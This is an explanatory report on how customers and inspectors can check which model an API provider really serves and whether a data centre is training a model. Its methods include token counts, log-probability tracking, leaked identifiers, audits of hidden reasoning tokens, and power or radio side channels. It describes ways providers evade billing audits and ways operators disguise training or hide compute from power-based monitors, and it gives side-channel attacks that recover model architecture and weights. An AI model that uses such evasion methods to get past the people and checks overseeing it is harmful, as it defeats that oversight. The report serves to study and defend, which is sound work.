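Error messages come from whichever layer of the service rejects a request, so they can reveal a change in how requests are routed. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent hourly requests for a single token to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models through OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to many providers. Between 16:00 and 17:00 UTC on 24 September 2025, the requests began to fail with an error requiring at least 16 output tokens. The same requests still worked on OpenAI's own API. The error called the setting `max_output_tokens`, the name OpenAI uses in its newer Responses interface, so OpenRouter may have switched to that interface during that hour. The error doesn't show whether the model also changed.

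### Using token counts to rule out a model

Token counts are more useful because a customer can often predict them. Developers of several major models publish their tokenizers, partly so that customers can check their bills, according to *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025). A customer can run the advertised model's tokenizer on a chosen text and compare the result with the count in the usage record.

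Numbers make good test strings because some tokenizers split them into single digits and others keep several digits together, as *LLM-as-Jev* (2026) illustrates. The tokenizer for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models gives each digit its own token, while the one for Meta's Llama 3 groups up to three. In the following example, the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 columns follow these real rules, and the last column is an invented reading from a service that claims to run Qwen2.5.

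| Text sent | Qwen2.5 tokens | Llama 3 tokens | Count in the usage record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 314 | 3 | 1 | 37 |
| 314159 | 6 | 2 | 38 |
| 314159265358 | 12 | 4 | 40 |

All the reported counts are too high because the service wraps each message in a template and may add hidden instructions. This extra text should be the same every time, so subtracting the right tokenizer's counts should leave the same number for every prompt. Subtracting the Llama 3 counts leaves 36 each time. Subtracting the Qwen2.5 counts leaves 34, 32 and 28, which a fixed wrapper cannot explain. The customer can conclude that the service didn't count these prompts with Qwen2.5's tokenizer.

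The result doesn't establish that the model is Llama 3, because OpenAI's GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 also group digits in threes. The customer would need other strings to tell them apart, such as "severability", which DeepSeek's tokenizer splits into two tokens and OpenAI's into three. Varied strings are generally better. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (2026) found that the gap between tokenizers depends on the kind of text, which also makes tokens per second an unreliable unit for comparing the speeds of different models.

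Even when token counts perfectly match a known tokenizer, many models remain candidates. *Qtok* (2024) counted only 13 distinct tokenizers among 58 models. Models in one family often share a tokenizer, so token counts can fail to reveal a switch to a smaller model from the same family.

Chen (2026), in *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage*, tested whether token counts can identify a model's family without access to the tokenizers. For each of 24 pairs of models on OpenRouter, he sent both models the same 30 texts, including code, emoji, Chinese and long repetitions, and subtracted one model's token count from the other's. A pair's score is the share of texts that gave the most common difference. If two services differ only by a fixed wrapper, the difference is the same for every text and the score is 1.

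On the first 12 pairs, models from the same family scored between 0.79 and 1, and unrelated models between 0.27 and 0.53. Chen set a threshold of 0.725 and applied it to the other 12 pairs, only six of which produced enough data. This threshold correctly classified both unrelated pairs but only two of the four related pairs. Two DeepSeek V4 models scored 0.43, lower than some unrelated models in the first group.

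This failure matters less to a customer checking one named model, who can use that model as the reference and doesn't have to recognise its relatives. The successes are more worrying, because Mistral's Ministral 3B and 8B scored a perfect 1. A provider could replace the larger with the smaller, and these counts would change only by a constant. Chen also did not compare two honest deployments of the same model, so the results don't give a customer the false-alarm rate.

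Some results suggest that the rate would not be zero. Two Qwen3 models scored 1 in two rounds and 0.67 in a third, although the texts and the advertised names had not changed. OpenRouter may have sent some requests to a host with a different template. Missing data was an even more common problem. In the second group, 157 otherwise successful replies contained no prompt count. Chen points out that a dishonest reseller could also rewrite the numbers.

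Unstable token counts can be a warning sign. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) compared 24 endpoints from "shadow APIs" (unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models) with the official versions. It repeatedly asked the same questions from two exam sets, giving 48 comparisons. In 10 of them, total token counts varied more than twice as much as on the official API, and in another 10 they varied less than 80% as much. Switching between models could cause the larger variation, but so could resending failed requests.

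### Hidden reasoning tokens and elapsed time

Reasoning models often write long reasoning before the answer, and many providers charge for this text without showing it. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) gives an example with 2,624 reasoning tokens and 326 answer tokens. The customer could see only 11% of the billed output tokens, and could not check the charge for the rest by recounting them.

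Elapsed time offers a partial check. The model has to generate the hidden tokens before the visible answer begins, so their number should satisfy

hidden tokens ≤ waiting time × fastest plausible generation speed

Suppose the visible answer streams at 50 tokens per second. At that speed, 2,624 hidden tokens would take about 52 seconds. If the answer begins after 10 seconds, the count would require the model to have produced more than 260 hidden tokens per second, over five times its visible speed, so the customer has reason to question it. If the answer begins after a minute, the count is plausible but unproven, because the request could have spent 50 seconds in a queue and the model could have reasoned for only 10.

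A token count can violate the limit even when the provider isn't overcharging. Speculative decoding may speed up the reasoning more than the answer, and a provider may run several lines of reasoning at once and bill for all of them. *Think Again or Think Longer?* (2026) notes that batching and caching also change how long a given number of tokens takes. The check is therefore best at catching counts that are many times too high, and it works better with a history of the same service than with a single reply.

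Comparing reasoning-token counts between models is less helpful. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) gave a graduate economics exam to many models, and the reported hidden-token counts for those capable of reasoning ranged from zero to many thousands. A count of zero is not suspicious by itself, because a model can also write its reasoning in the visible answer.

### Audits of token bills

Published audits of hidden tokens use evidence other than timing. In *CoIn* (2025), the provider divides the hidden text into blocks and commits to them through a hash tree, a structure of short digital summaries that would no longer match if anyone altered a block later. A trusted auditor then samples blocks and checks whether the tokens in each block fit the block as a whole, and whether the block fits the answer. This audit detected inflated counts up to 94.7% of the time. PALACE, the method in *Predictive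 Auditing of Hidden Tokens*, instead estimates the reasoning's length from the question and the answer, and flags bills far from the estimate.

Both methods test whether a count is plausible without observing the computation. Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026) evaded these two audits and a third, statistical one in *Token Inflation*, because a provider can tailor the evidence it supplies to whatever the auditor checks. The 94.7% figure therefore applies to the kinds of cheating CoIn was tested on, and is weak evidence of how it would perform against a provider that has studied the audit.

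A provider can also report every token correctly and still inflate the bill by making the model wordier. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents five methods, including a hidden instruction to elaborate and extra training. Each made the average answer more than ten times as long, while accuracy fell by an average of only 1.88 percentage points.

The audit by Chen and colleagues relies on the difficulty of getting even longer answers from a model that already gives long ones. The auditor sends each question twice, once unchanged and once with a request that encourages a longer answer. The request lengthens the answer much more on a normal service than on a manipulated one. On four open models, the audit had an average detection rate of 85.1% and a false-alarm rate below 2%. It flagged 7 of 15 commercial services. If the same false-alarm rate held there,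 false alarms would account for less than one of the seven on average, but Chen and colleagues could not confirm what the services were doing. Their definition of manipulation also covers undisclosed instructions that a provider added because it believed longer answers were better.

Tying a token count to the computation requires the provider's help. Du, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Where Did My Tokens Go?*, propose that the provider either run the model in protected hardware that signs a record of each step, or commit to a record at the time and produce a cryptographic proof if an auditor asks for one. A simpler version with only signed receipts kept throughput between 94% and 107% of normal on five models. But a signed receipt proves only who reported the count, and Du and colleagues timed the deferred proofs separately, on only eight calls, so the throughput figures don't show how much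 full verification would slow the service.

*Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses another response field, the short summary of the reasoning that some providers show. An auditor prepares an add-on for each approved model that makes secretly chosen words slightly more common in the model's summaries, then checks later summaries for those words. The method can detect a summary from the wrong model, but a provider could still use the approved model for the summary and a cheaper one for the answer.

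### Tracking log-probabilities

Log-probabilities are harder to fake than a model's name, because the model calculates them and almost any change to its weights shifts them. Outsiders have used them to recover a model's width. Chauvin and colleagues use them for the simpler task of detecting whether a service has changed.

They send the single letter "x", ask for one token of output, and record the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens, of which services return between 5 and 20. The values fluctuate even when the model stays the same, since other requests in the batch and differences between processors affect the arithmetic. Chauvin and colleagues therefore average each token's log-probability over several requests and compare the averages from two periods:

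S = average over tokens of |mean in period 1 − mean in period 2|

If three tokens have means of −0.2, −2.1 and −3.0 in the first period and −0.3, −1.8 and −3.2 in the second, the differences are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2, and S is 0.2. To check whether that is more than noise, the software pools all the replies, repeatedly splits them at random into two groups, and recalculates S for each split. If only 3 random splits in 1,000 give a value of at least 0.2, the p-value is 0.003, and the service has probably changed.

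To measure the method's sensitivity, Chauvin and colleagues made 58 altered versions of each of five open models with up to 8 billion parameters. They trained some versions on a few extra examples, removed weights from others, and added random noise to the rest. Each test compared ten replies from the original with ten from one altered version.

| Method | Chance of ranking a changed model above an unchanged one | Cost of one sample an hour for a year |
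|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Scores on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Comparison of the text of answers | 0.670 | $146 |

A value of 0.5 in the middle column would mean the method did no better than guessing. Log-probability tracking reliably detected the removal of about one weight in a thousand, while comparing answers worked only once half the weights were gone. Log-probability tracking could also detect a single step of ordinary training. It did much worse with LoRA, a less resource-intensive kind of training that adjusts a model through small add-on matrices. In one model, a single LoRA step changed the weights about 3,000 times less than an ordinary step, so the one-step result does not extend to LoRA.

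The $0.14 pays for one request an hour at GPT-4.1's prices. Collecting two sets of ten replies to compare would therefore take 20 hours. A customer who wanted an earlier warning would have to pay for more requests, but the cost would still be trivial.

Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months in 2025. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Fireworks had the highest rate, at 2.2, while 19 OpenAI endpoints showed none. All but three of the suspected changes affected open models, whose users might expect the version they chose to stay the same.

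These figures leave out small changes. To avoid false alarms, Chauvin and colleagues counted a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An S of 1.0 means the probabilities of the listed tokens typically shifted by a factor of about 2.7, far more than the smallest changes detectable in the laboratory. OpenAI could therefore have made many minor updates even though its count was zero.

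The 37 changes are also unconfirmed. Lambda and Nebius declined to discuss theirs, although Nebius said it makes changes regularly, and xAI and Fireworks did not reply. A detected change may be minor. In one case at the provider Chutes, the text of the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change to the tokenizer. New hardware or a new hidden instruction can also trigger a detection. The method requires log-probabilities, which were available from only 164 of the 710 OpenRouter endpoints that responded in this study.

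### Identifiers that exposed a model or a route

In March 2026, the company behind the coding tool Cursor launched a model called Composer 2. Its announcement did not mention that it had built the model on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. A developer known as Fynn soon found this identifier in Cursor's API traffic, as Sharma (2026), in *Cursor Shipped Composer 2. One API Call Told the Real Story*, recounts:

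accounts/anysphere/models/kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast

Anysphere is Cursor's parent company, "k2p5" evidently stands for K2.5, and "rl" probably stands for reinforcement learning, a kind of further training. Sharma places the string in a response, while VentureBeat reports that Fynn intercepted an outgoing request. The difference affects the string's value as evidence, because a name in a request may determine which model the server runs, whereas a name in a response may be only a label.

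Cursor then confirmed the connection. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026), Cursor vice-president Lee Robinson said that only about a quarter of the computing work behind Composer 2 came from the base model and the rest from Cursor's own training. The identifier had correctly revealed the model's origin, but it would have been wrong to conclude from it that Cursor was selling unmodified Kimi K2.5.

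In the other case, ChatGPT users reported in September 2025 that the service was sending some messages to a model other than the one they had selected. *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, a user's own account, attributes the discovery on 27 September to telemetry, the technical data that an application exchanges with its servers. Users found the name "gpt-5-chat-safety".

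OpenAI's head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, responded to the leaked name the next day in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced. He didn't use the name, but he confirmed that when a conversation turned to sensitive or emotional topics, the system might switch individual messages to a reasoning model or a version of GPT-5 designed for such topics. OpenAI had announced routing for moments of "acute distress" earlier that month, but The Decoder points out that Turley described a wider range of conversations.

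Turley added that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked. That answer is generated text, and its accuracy depends on the information the system gives the model.

### Why a contradiction carries more weight

A name that matches the advertised model is weak evidence that the provider is serving that model, because honest and dishonest providers would both normally send it. Honest providers rarely send a name that contradicts the advertisement, and dishonest ones have a strong incentive to remove it, so a contradictory name usually means somebody made a mistake.

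Suppose that 10% of services substitute another model for the one they advertise. Suppose also that the model name in the response contradicts the advertised one on 5% of these services, because of carelessness, and on 0.1% of honest ones, because of an old label or a configuration error. A matching name then lowers the probability of substitution only from 10% to 9.6%, while a contradictory name raises it to 85%.

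The second result depends heavily on how often honest services send a wrong name. If the rate is 1% instead of 0.1%, the probability of substitution falls to 36%. Such errors can happen because developers reuse old names, and because some software reports a familiar model's name only to stay compatible with other programs. A screenshot of a leaked identifier proves little until someone else reproduces it. In the Cursor case, the string mattered mainly because it gave people something specific to ask about, and the company's confirmation settled the question.

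## What power use and hardware traces reveal

Running a model uses electricity and moves data through memory. Researchers have measured both to recover the layers of small networks, and to tell whether a chip is training a model or serving one. Measurements of a whole building mainly put an upper limit on how much computing could be taking place there. The hardware also leaves small numerical traces in the output, which an ordinary API customer can look for.

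### How signals near the chip follow a network's layers

A chip uses energy whenever its circuits switch. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, start from the standard formula:

power = αCV²f + static power

C is the total capacitance of the chip's logic, α is the fraction of it that switches in each clock cycle, V is the voltage and f is the clock frequency. Some layers of a network do a lot of arithmetic and others spend most of their time fetching data from memory, so α, and with it the power draw, changes from layer to layer.

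The changing currents also create electromagnetic fields. *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, a 2021 paper on the GPU's magnetic side channel, found a strong correlation between the magnetic signal and the network's steps. Magnetic signals fade so quickly that a sensor has to sit within millimetres of the power cable, but radio waves travel further. *Peering Inside the Black-Box*, a 2026 conference paper by Xiao, Feng and colleagues, explains that a graphics card's memory clocks and voltage regulators constantly emit radio waves. Memory traffic changes the strength of these waves, so they carry the network's pattern of memory access much as an AM radio signal carries sound.

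Chips also have performance counters, which record internal events such as memory reads. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) reports that a system called WAVE used 24 detailed counters to identify families of inference workload with 87–93% accuracy, but reading the counters made the workloads take 13 to 54 times as long.

### Experiments that recovered a model's architecture

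Xiao and colleagues tried to reconstruct the architecture of unfamiliar networks from a computer's radio signals. They trained their software first on memory-access records, which are easy to collect, from 2,300 networks, and then on radio signals from 260 others. They tested it on another 260, using five consumer graphics cards and an antenna one metre from the computer. The software assigned 97.6% of time steps to the right type of layer and correctly identified 94.0% of layer settings, such as the number of attention heads.

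The 97.6% figure somewhat overstates the accuracy of the reconstructions, because long layers fill most of the time steps. Judged by the sequence of layers, the reconstructions needed corrections amounting to 14% of the true sequence on average, and 20% for the image network ResNet-101. Accuracy per time step was still about 87% at five metres but fell to 42% at seven. A concrete wall made little difference, but accuracy fell to an average of 70.5% on cards from a different generation, and to 67% when the software had trained on one programming library and the target used another. Like the packet fingerprints, these signals depend on the deployment as well as the model.

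In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) tried to recover the weights themselves. They held a probe over the exposed chip of a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer, while it ran a two-layer image network on known inputs. For each possible value of a weight, they predicted how power use should vary from input to input, and kept the value whose predictions best matched the measurements. Kocher's timing attack tests guesses in much the same way. Horvath and colleagues also detected signals from a language model on a consumer graphics card 100 cm away, through glass, but they call that part exploratory.

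The experiment closest to a commercial service is *Energon* (Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues, 2025), which needed no probe. The researchers ran eight language models on an NVIDIA A40, a data-centre card, and read the card's power use and temperature about seven times a second with a standard command that any user can run. They assumed that the attacker rents part of the same card as the victim. The readings cover the whole card even when the provider divides it between customers. Software trained on two-minute recordings identified a language model's family correctly 95% of the time, and accuracy stayed above 89% when other processes were running.

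These conditions still favoured the attack, because the largest models had about 3 billion parameters, the card cooled to 28°C before each recording, and the training and test recordings came from the same models. NVIDIA responded that operators should disable these readings in security-sensitive settings. The survey *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures* (2025) describes another attack in which power traces from cloud GPUs revealed model families and variants.

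None of the three teams tested a large language model spread over many data-centre chips and serving many customers. In that setup, each chip would emit the signal of only part of the model, and the batch of requests would keep changing. Xiao and colleagues suggest using several antennas to separate the chips' signals, but leave this for future work.

### Numerical traces of the hardware in the output

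Computers round the result of each calculation, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps four significant digits and has to add 1,000, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 1,000, rounding removes each 0.4 and the total stays at 1,000. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding 1,000 gives 1,000.8, which rounds to 1,001.

A language model adds thousands of products for every number it computes, and a GPU divides this work among many small processors. The division depends on the kernel, the program that carries out one operation on the chip. Different chips often need different kernels, and different batch sizes can too, because they change the shapes of the matrices. Dividing the work differently can change the order in which the products are added, and therefore how the result is rounded. This explains the small fluctuations in log-probabilities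 that Chauvin and colleagues had to average out. The text usually stays the same, but if two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one ranks first, and the rest of the answer may then diverge.

Removing this variation takes some effort. *BlockLock* (2026) keeps the batch shape fixed to make inference reproducible. For its tests on three types of NVIDIA GPU, it also turned off a lower-precision arithmetic mode and one method of computing attention.

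*Hardware and Software Platform Inference* (Zhang, Foerster and colleagues, 2024) uses small numerical differences in a model's outputs to identify the type of GPU and the software running it, from inputs and outputs alone. A customer could, for example, check whether a service that advertises H100s really uses them. In a white-box setting, where the tester has access to the model itself, the method told GPUs apart with 83.9% to 100% accuracy. If the model is open, a customer could run the published weights on several types of chip to get reference outputs. Nobody outside the company can do this for a closed model, and a small numerical difference could come from the chip, the software or a slight change to the weights.

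### Telling training from inference

A cloud company that rents out chips may want to know whether a customer is training a model or only running one. Both begin with a forward pass, in which the model processes its input. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how each weight should change, and then an optimizer update, which changes the weights. The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass.

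In a large training run, thousands of chips usually work in sync. They compute, exchange their results and start again about once a second. During each exchange, power use falls by around 30% and the network carries a burst of traffic. Inference has no such fixed cycle, because requests arrive irregularly and join or leave the batch at every step.

Training and inference also differ in utilization. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) describes training runs that keep chips at or near their rated power for days to months, with sudden drops when many of them go idle. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites cloud measurements showing that an operator could connect about 3% more equipment without exceeding its power limit for training, and 21% more for inference, where the servers rarely peak together.

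Rahman and Tajdari tested whether the simple readings built into every recent NVIDIA GPU are enough to detect training. They recorded nine readings once a second, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speed, in about 1,400 runs on nine types of GPU. A random forest distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. It wrongly flagged 3.06% of the recordings of other work as training, so in a check of 10,000 chips all doing other work, it would flag about 300. A stricter threshold would lower that number but miss more training.

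The researchers also disguised training in 20 general ways, such as slowing it down, mixing it with inference or imitating other programs. A detector trained only on ordinary workloads missed some disguises completely. One trained on all but one disguise averaged 95.2% accuracy on the disguise left out. That average excludes attacks designed with knowledge of the detector, on which accuracy ranged from 43% to 87%.

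Disguised training was easier to catch when it ran on several GPUs, with detection rates of at least 99.6%. Rahman and Tajdari write that the detector learned to recognise traffic on NVLink, NVIDIA's direct connection between chips. But none of the nine readings measures NVLink traffic, so the detector probably relied on indirect effects such as changes in power.

All these results depend on genuine readings, and an operator who controls the machine's software could replace them with a recording of permitted work. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, therefore clamped an external probe around the power cable of one NVIDIA H200 and sampled the current 10 million times a second. From five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads, their software separated training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy,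 even for models it had not seen. The clearest sign of training was a brief drop in power during the optimizer update, when the chip is mostly waiting for memory.

Gargiulo and Kulp made sure every training recording included at least one complete update. A real training run could go longer than five seconds without one, so a five-second recording might miss the clearest sign of training. They also tested four disguises, which slowed training by 28% to 69%. For each disguise, they tested a detector trained on the other three. It caught at least 99% of recordings for three of the disguises but only 48–88% for the fourth, which hid small, occasional updates among ordinary inference. Adding a rule that looks for the brief drop in power raised this to at least 98%. They designed the rule with this disguise in mind, so the higher figure is weaker evidence that the detector would catch a new one.

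### Finding training from a building's power meter

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, look for the once-a-second rhythm in the electricity use of a whole facility. In a real training run, this rhythm drifts as chips overheat or network links slow down, so searching for one fixed frequency works poorly. Their software divides a five-minute recording into overlapping 16-second frames, measures how strongly the power oscillates at each frequency, and looks for a strong oscillation whose frequency changes only slowly from frame to frame.

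A fixed-frequency test detected 98% of training runs when their rhythm was steady, but 23% when it drifted moderately. The new method still detected all of them under moderate drift. Under the greatest drift, it detected 96%, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second.

The only disguise that often worked was extreme variation in the amount of work between updates. The strongest version hid 73% of five-minute recordings, but a full day of monitoring still detected 87% of these runs. Training a small model (30 million parameters) with this disguise took 93% more computation to reach the same result.

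| Source | Measurement | Equipment | Main result | Hardest disguise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Built-in readings, once a second | Nine types of GPU | 98.2% accuracy | 43–87% |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Probe on the power cable | One H200 | 97% accuracy | 48–88%, or at least 98% with the extra rule |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Facility power meter | Simulation | At least 96% of training caught | 27% in five minutes, 87% in a day |

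The last row is the weakest evidence because every facility recording in that study is simulated. Kimpson and colleagues based the training part on published measurements but designed the inference part themselves and did not check it against real data. They also warn that the method detects a rhythm rather than training itself. Some legitimate inference, such as running a model on a large batch of test questions, could have a similar rhythm. An operator could also even out the load with batteries, and the inspector would then need a meter between the batteries and the chips.

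### How much computing a power reading can hide

An inspector may also want to know whether an operator did more computing than it declared. Rahman and Tajdari call energy a fundamental constraint because training on a given amount of text takes about three times as much energy as running the model on it. But an outsider doesn't know how much text the chips processed, and the energy per operation varies.

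In their study of covert computing, Kimpson and colleagues measured this variation on NVIDIA A100s. A 16-bit operation took between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending partly on the numbers involved. An operator can do the declared work cheaply, let the inspector assume that it was expensive, and spend the difference on hidden work:

hidden operations ≤ (uncertainty in declared energy + uncertainty in overhead) ÷ energy per hidden operation

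An A100 can do at most 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second. If the declared work uses 42% of that, it does 131 trillion. If the energy used per declared operation is uncertain by 1.09 picojoules, up to 143 watts could be going to hidden work. Uncertainty about the chip's overhead adds 41 watts, for a total of 184. Hidden 8-bit operations can use as little as 0.51 picojoules each, so 184 watts could power about 361 trillion of them a second. That is 1.16 times the chip's maximum 16-bit rate, but the chip does 8-bit operations twice as fast, so they fit in the time the declared work leaves free.

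This is a worst case that may not be achievable. In a test, Kimpson and colleagues hid work equal to 41% of the chip's capacity without raising its total energy use above that of an honest run. The theoretical limit falls to 5.9% if the inspector can observe the clock speed, repeat the declared work on similar hardware and make further assumptions about the hidden work. However, no method of observing the clock speed is ready for use. Kimpson and colleagues conclude that power readings alone constrain computing only weakly.

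### What electricity use and images show about a facility

Over longer periods, power use is weaker evidence of the kind of work being done. *Unlocking AI Data Center Interconnection Capacity* (2026) compares artificial daily profiles in which average power is 98.7% of the peak for training and 92.3% for inference. A real facility may do both, and *Workload composition smooths aggregate power demand while sustaining short-horizon ramps* (2026) models a facility where training jobs use the chips that inference leaves free. A monthly electricity bill would reveal little about the mix of training and inference.

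Electricity use is better for estimating a facility's total capacity. Satellite images can help by showing the size of the buildings, cooling equipment and electrical substations, and thermal images can show whether the site gives off heat. If a site can draw 100 megawatts and each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, the site can run at most about 71,000 chips at full power. The estimate depends on the type of chip, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists mixtures of old and new chips, or of AI and other chips, as a difficulty for data-centre checks.

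Neither kind of evidence can identify the model. A 100-megawatt data center could serve one large model or many small ones, and replacing one model with another might not change the building's power use or heat. At most, a customer could use the total capacity to question a claim about the scale of a service.

### Proposals for checking agreements

Most of this research aims to help governments enforce limits on AI development. From October 2023 until January 2025, a US executive order required developers to report training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations, and researchers have since proposed international limits. Inspectors would need a way to check compliance without trusting the operator.

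*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes network taps that record random samples of the data entering and leaving AI chips. Taps on the connections of individual chips would be very difficult to install, while taps further away would capture less. Inspectors would also have to check that no data was leaving by another route. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) gives a schematic design for a gateway device that would capture this traffic in a way both sides could trust. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements* suggests simpler measures that may be easier to introduce, using jointly monitored fences, gates and cameras to stop anyone from secretly moving chips. It estimates that this will be feasible within two years.

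The researchers who tested power signals acknowledge that parts of their work remain unproven. Rahman and Tajdari's method needs readings that the operator cannot alter, which would require new hardware security features. Gargiulo and Kulp tested one chip and a few disguises, and expect that an external probe would need physical access and probably continuous on-site monitoring. Kimpson and colleagues still need to test their facility-level method on a real group of chips with an external meter.

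These methods would distinguish training from inference or limit the amount of computing, but would not identify the model being served. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that if network taps could also send data into a cluster, inspectors might be able to confirm that most of its memory held particular model weights at a given moment. This would come closer to identifying the model, but it would leave some memory unchecked and require far more cooperation from a provider than any test an API customer can run.

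## How to tell a change of model from ordinary variation in service

A service can become faster, slower or worse while the model behind it stays the same. To rule out ordinary explanations before suspecting a substitution, a customer needs a fair comparison and some idea of how often the test produces a false alarm when the provider is honest. Researchers have estimated this rate for several tests based on the returned text.

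### Ordinary causes of change

The table lists common causes of a change in the signals, with a simple check for each.

| Cause | What the customer may notice | Simple check |
|---|---|---|
| Heavier load | Longer wait for the first token, slower stream | Repeat at a quiet hour |
| Larger batches | Slower stream, small shifts in log-probabilities | Repeat at a quiet hour |
| Another region | Longer or shorter wait for the first token | Fix the region if the provider allows it |
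| New hardware | New speed, small numerical changes | Compare the text of many replies |
| Software update | New speed or packet pattern | Compare the text of many replies |
| Prompt caching | Much shorter wait for the first token | Begin every prompt differently |
| Routing between server groups | Speeds that fall into two or more clusters | Start new sessions |
| Network delay | Similar delays on unrelated services | Time another service over the same connection |

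None of these checks is conclusive. For example, a slowdown that disappears at night suggests heavy load, but the provider could also be switching to a cheaper model at busy times.

Speed can differ greatly between providers serving the same model. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) studied requests to open models made from October to December 2025 through AI Ping, a service that routes requests among providers. Most providers charged within 5% of the official price for popular models, but their speeds varied much more. For DeepSeek-V3.2, routing requests among providers gave an average speed about 90% higher than DeepSeek's own service. Several of the researchers disclose that they work for the company behind AI Ping, which benefits if customers think these differences matter.

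For several models, the wait for the first token was shorter in the last week of the study than in the first week after the model became available, probably because providers had improved their deployments. Demand was lowest between 6 and 8 in the morning and highest between 3 and 4 in the afternoon. Some providers responded slowly to fewer than 0.3% of requests while handling over a million, whereas others approached 5% with less traffic. Li and colleagues do not publish their threshold for "slow", so these rates are useful only for comparing providers.

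*WANSpec* (2026) measured how delay varied with region and time of day for a single model, Claude 3 Haiku, on Amazon's Bedrock service. Clients in seven regions took more than 900,000 measurements of the time to first token from servers in six regions. The delay generally grew with distance. Some server regions were also consistently slower than others, and delays in some followed a daily pattern, most likely because requests waited longer where the processors were busier. A morning measurement in one region and an afternoon measurement in another could therefore differ a good deal without any change of model.

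*What Limits Agentic Systems Efficiency?* (2025) found that response times at the provider Together AI varied less on dedicated hardware than on the cheaper shared service. The same slowdown is therefore stronger evidence of a real change if it occurs on dedicated hardware.

### A drop in quality without a change of model

Load might affect quality as well as speed. *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance* (2026) suggests that the steps providers take to keep responses fast at busy times can make the output worse. Anthropic says it never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load. The quality of its Claude models did fall in August and September 2025, but for other reasons, which Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes.

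The first was a routing error. From 5 August, about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for an upcoming version that could accept a million tokens. A routine change to load balancing on 29 August increased the number of misrouted requests, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of users of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server.

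The other two faults began in late August. A configuration error on servers with Google's TPU chips occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely, so Thai or Chinese characters could appear in an answer to an English question. A change to the code that selects tokens exposed a compiler bug, which sometimes made the software discard the most probable token. The bug appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, and the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

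A customer who compared Sonnet 4's replies from July and late August might have found a real difference and wrongly concluded that Anthropic had switched to another model. The cause was a routing error, which would have looked like partial substitution because it affected only some requests. Comparing platforms would not have distinguished the error from substitution. Misrouting on Amazon Bedrock never exceeded 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, but a provider that substituted the model on only one platform would produce a similar difference between platforms. The routing explanation comes from Anthropic, and an outside test could not have confirmed it.

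Anthropic's routing in this case was "sticky", meaning that once a request reached the wrong server, follow-up requests were likely to go there too. One tester could send 200 requests and find nearly all of them affected, while another could find none. Two hundred requests from one session can therefore contain much less information than one request from each of 200 sessions.

### Designing a fair comparison

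The basic design is to send the same prompts to the suspect service and a trusted reference, alternating between them so that both face similar conditions. Suppose the reference takes 540 ms to return its first token on Monday and the suspect takes 620 ms. On Friday they take 640 and 720 ms. Both have slowed by 100 ms, which a slower network connection would explain.

Alternating between the two services controls only for variation whose causes they share. If the suspect service is busier on Friday and the reference is not, the timing gap between them will grow even if both providers are honest. Two honest providers with different hardware will usually show a gap from the start, so a change in the gap is more informative than the gap itself in a timing test. A text test can use the developer's official API as its reference or, for an open model, a copy on the tester's own computer.

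The tester should also start each prompt with different text, to avoid measuring the cache, and fix the length of the reply, because a model that became wordier after an update could look slower.

The measurements should cover several days, including a weekend, and different times of day. The tester should choose the statistical test, its threshold and the number of requests before looking at the results. Someone who tries 20 independent comparisons, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, has a 64% chance of at least one.

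### How many requests are enough

The number of requests depends on how much the timings vary and how small a difference the tester wants to detect. For a comparison of two averages, a standard formula gives the number needed from each service:

n ≈ 2(z_α + z_β)²σ² ÷ Δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation from one request to the next, and Δ is the smallest difference worth detecting. The value z_α sets the false-alarm rate and is 1.96 for a two-sided test at 5%. The value z_β sets the power, the chance of detecting a difference of size Δ, and is 1.28 for 90% power.

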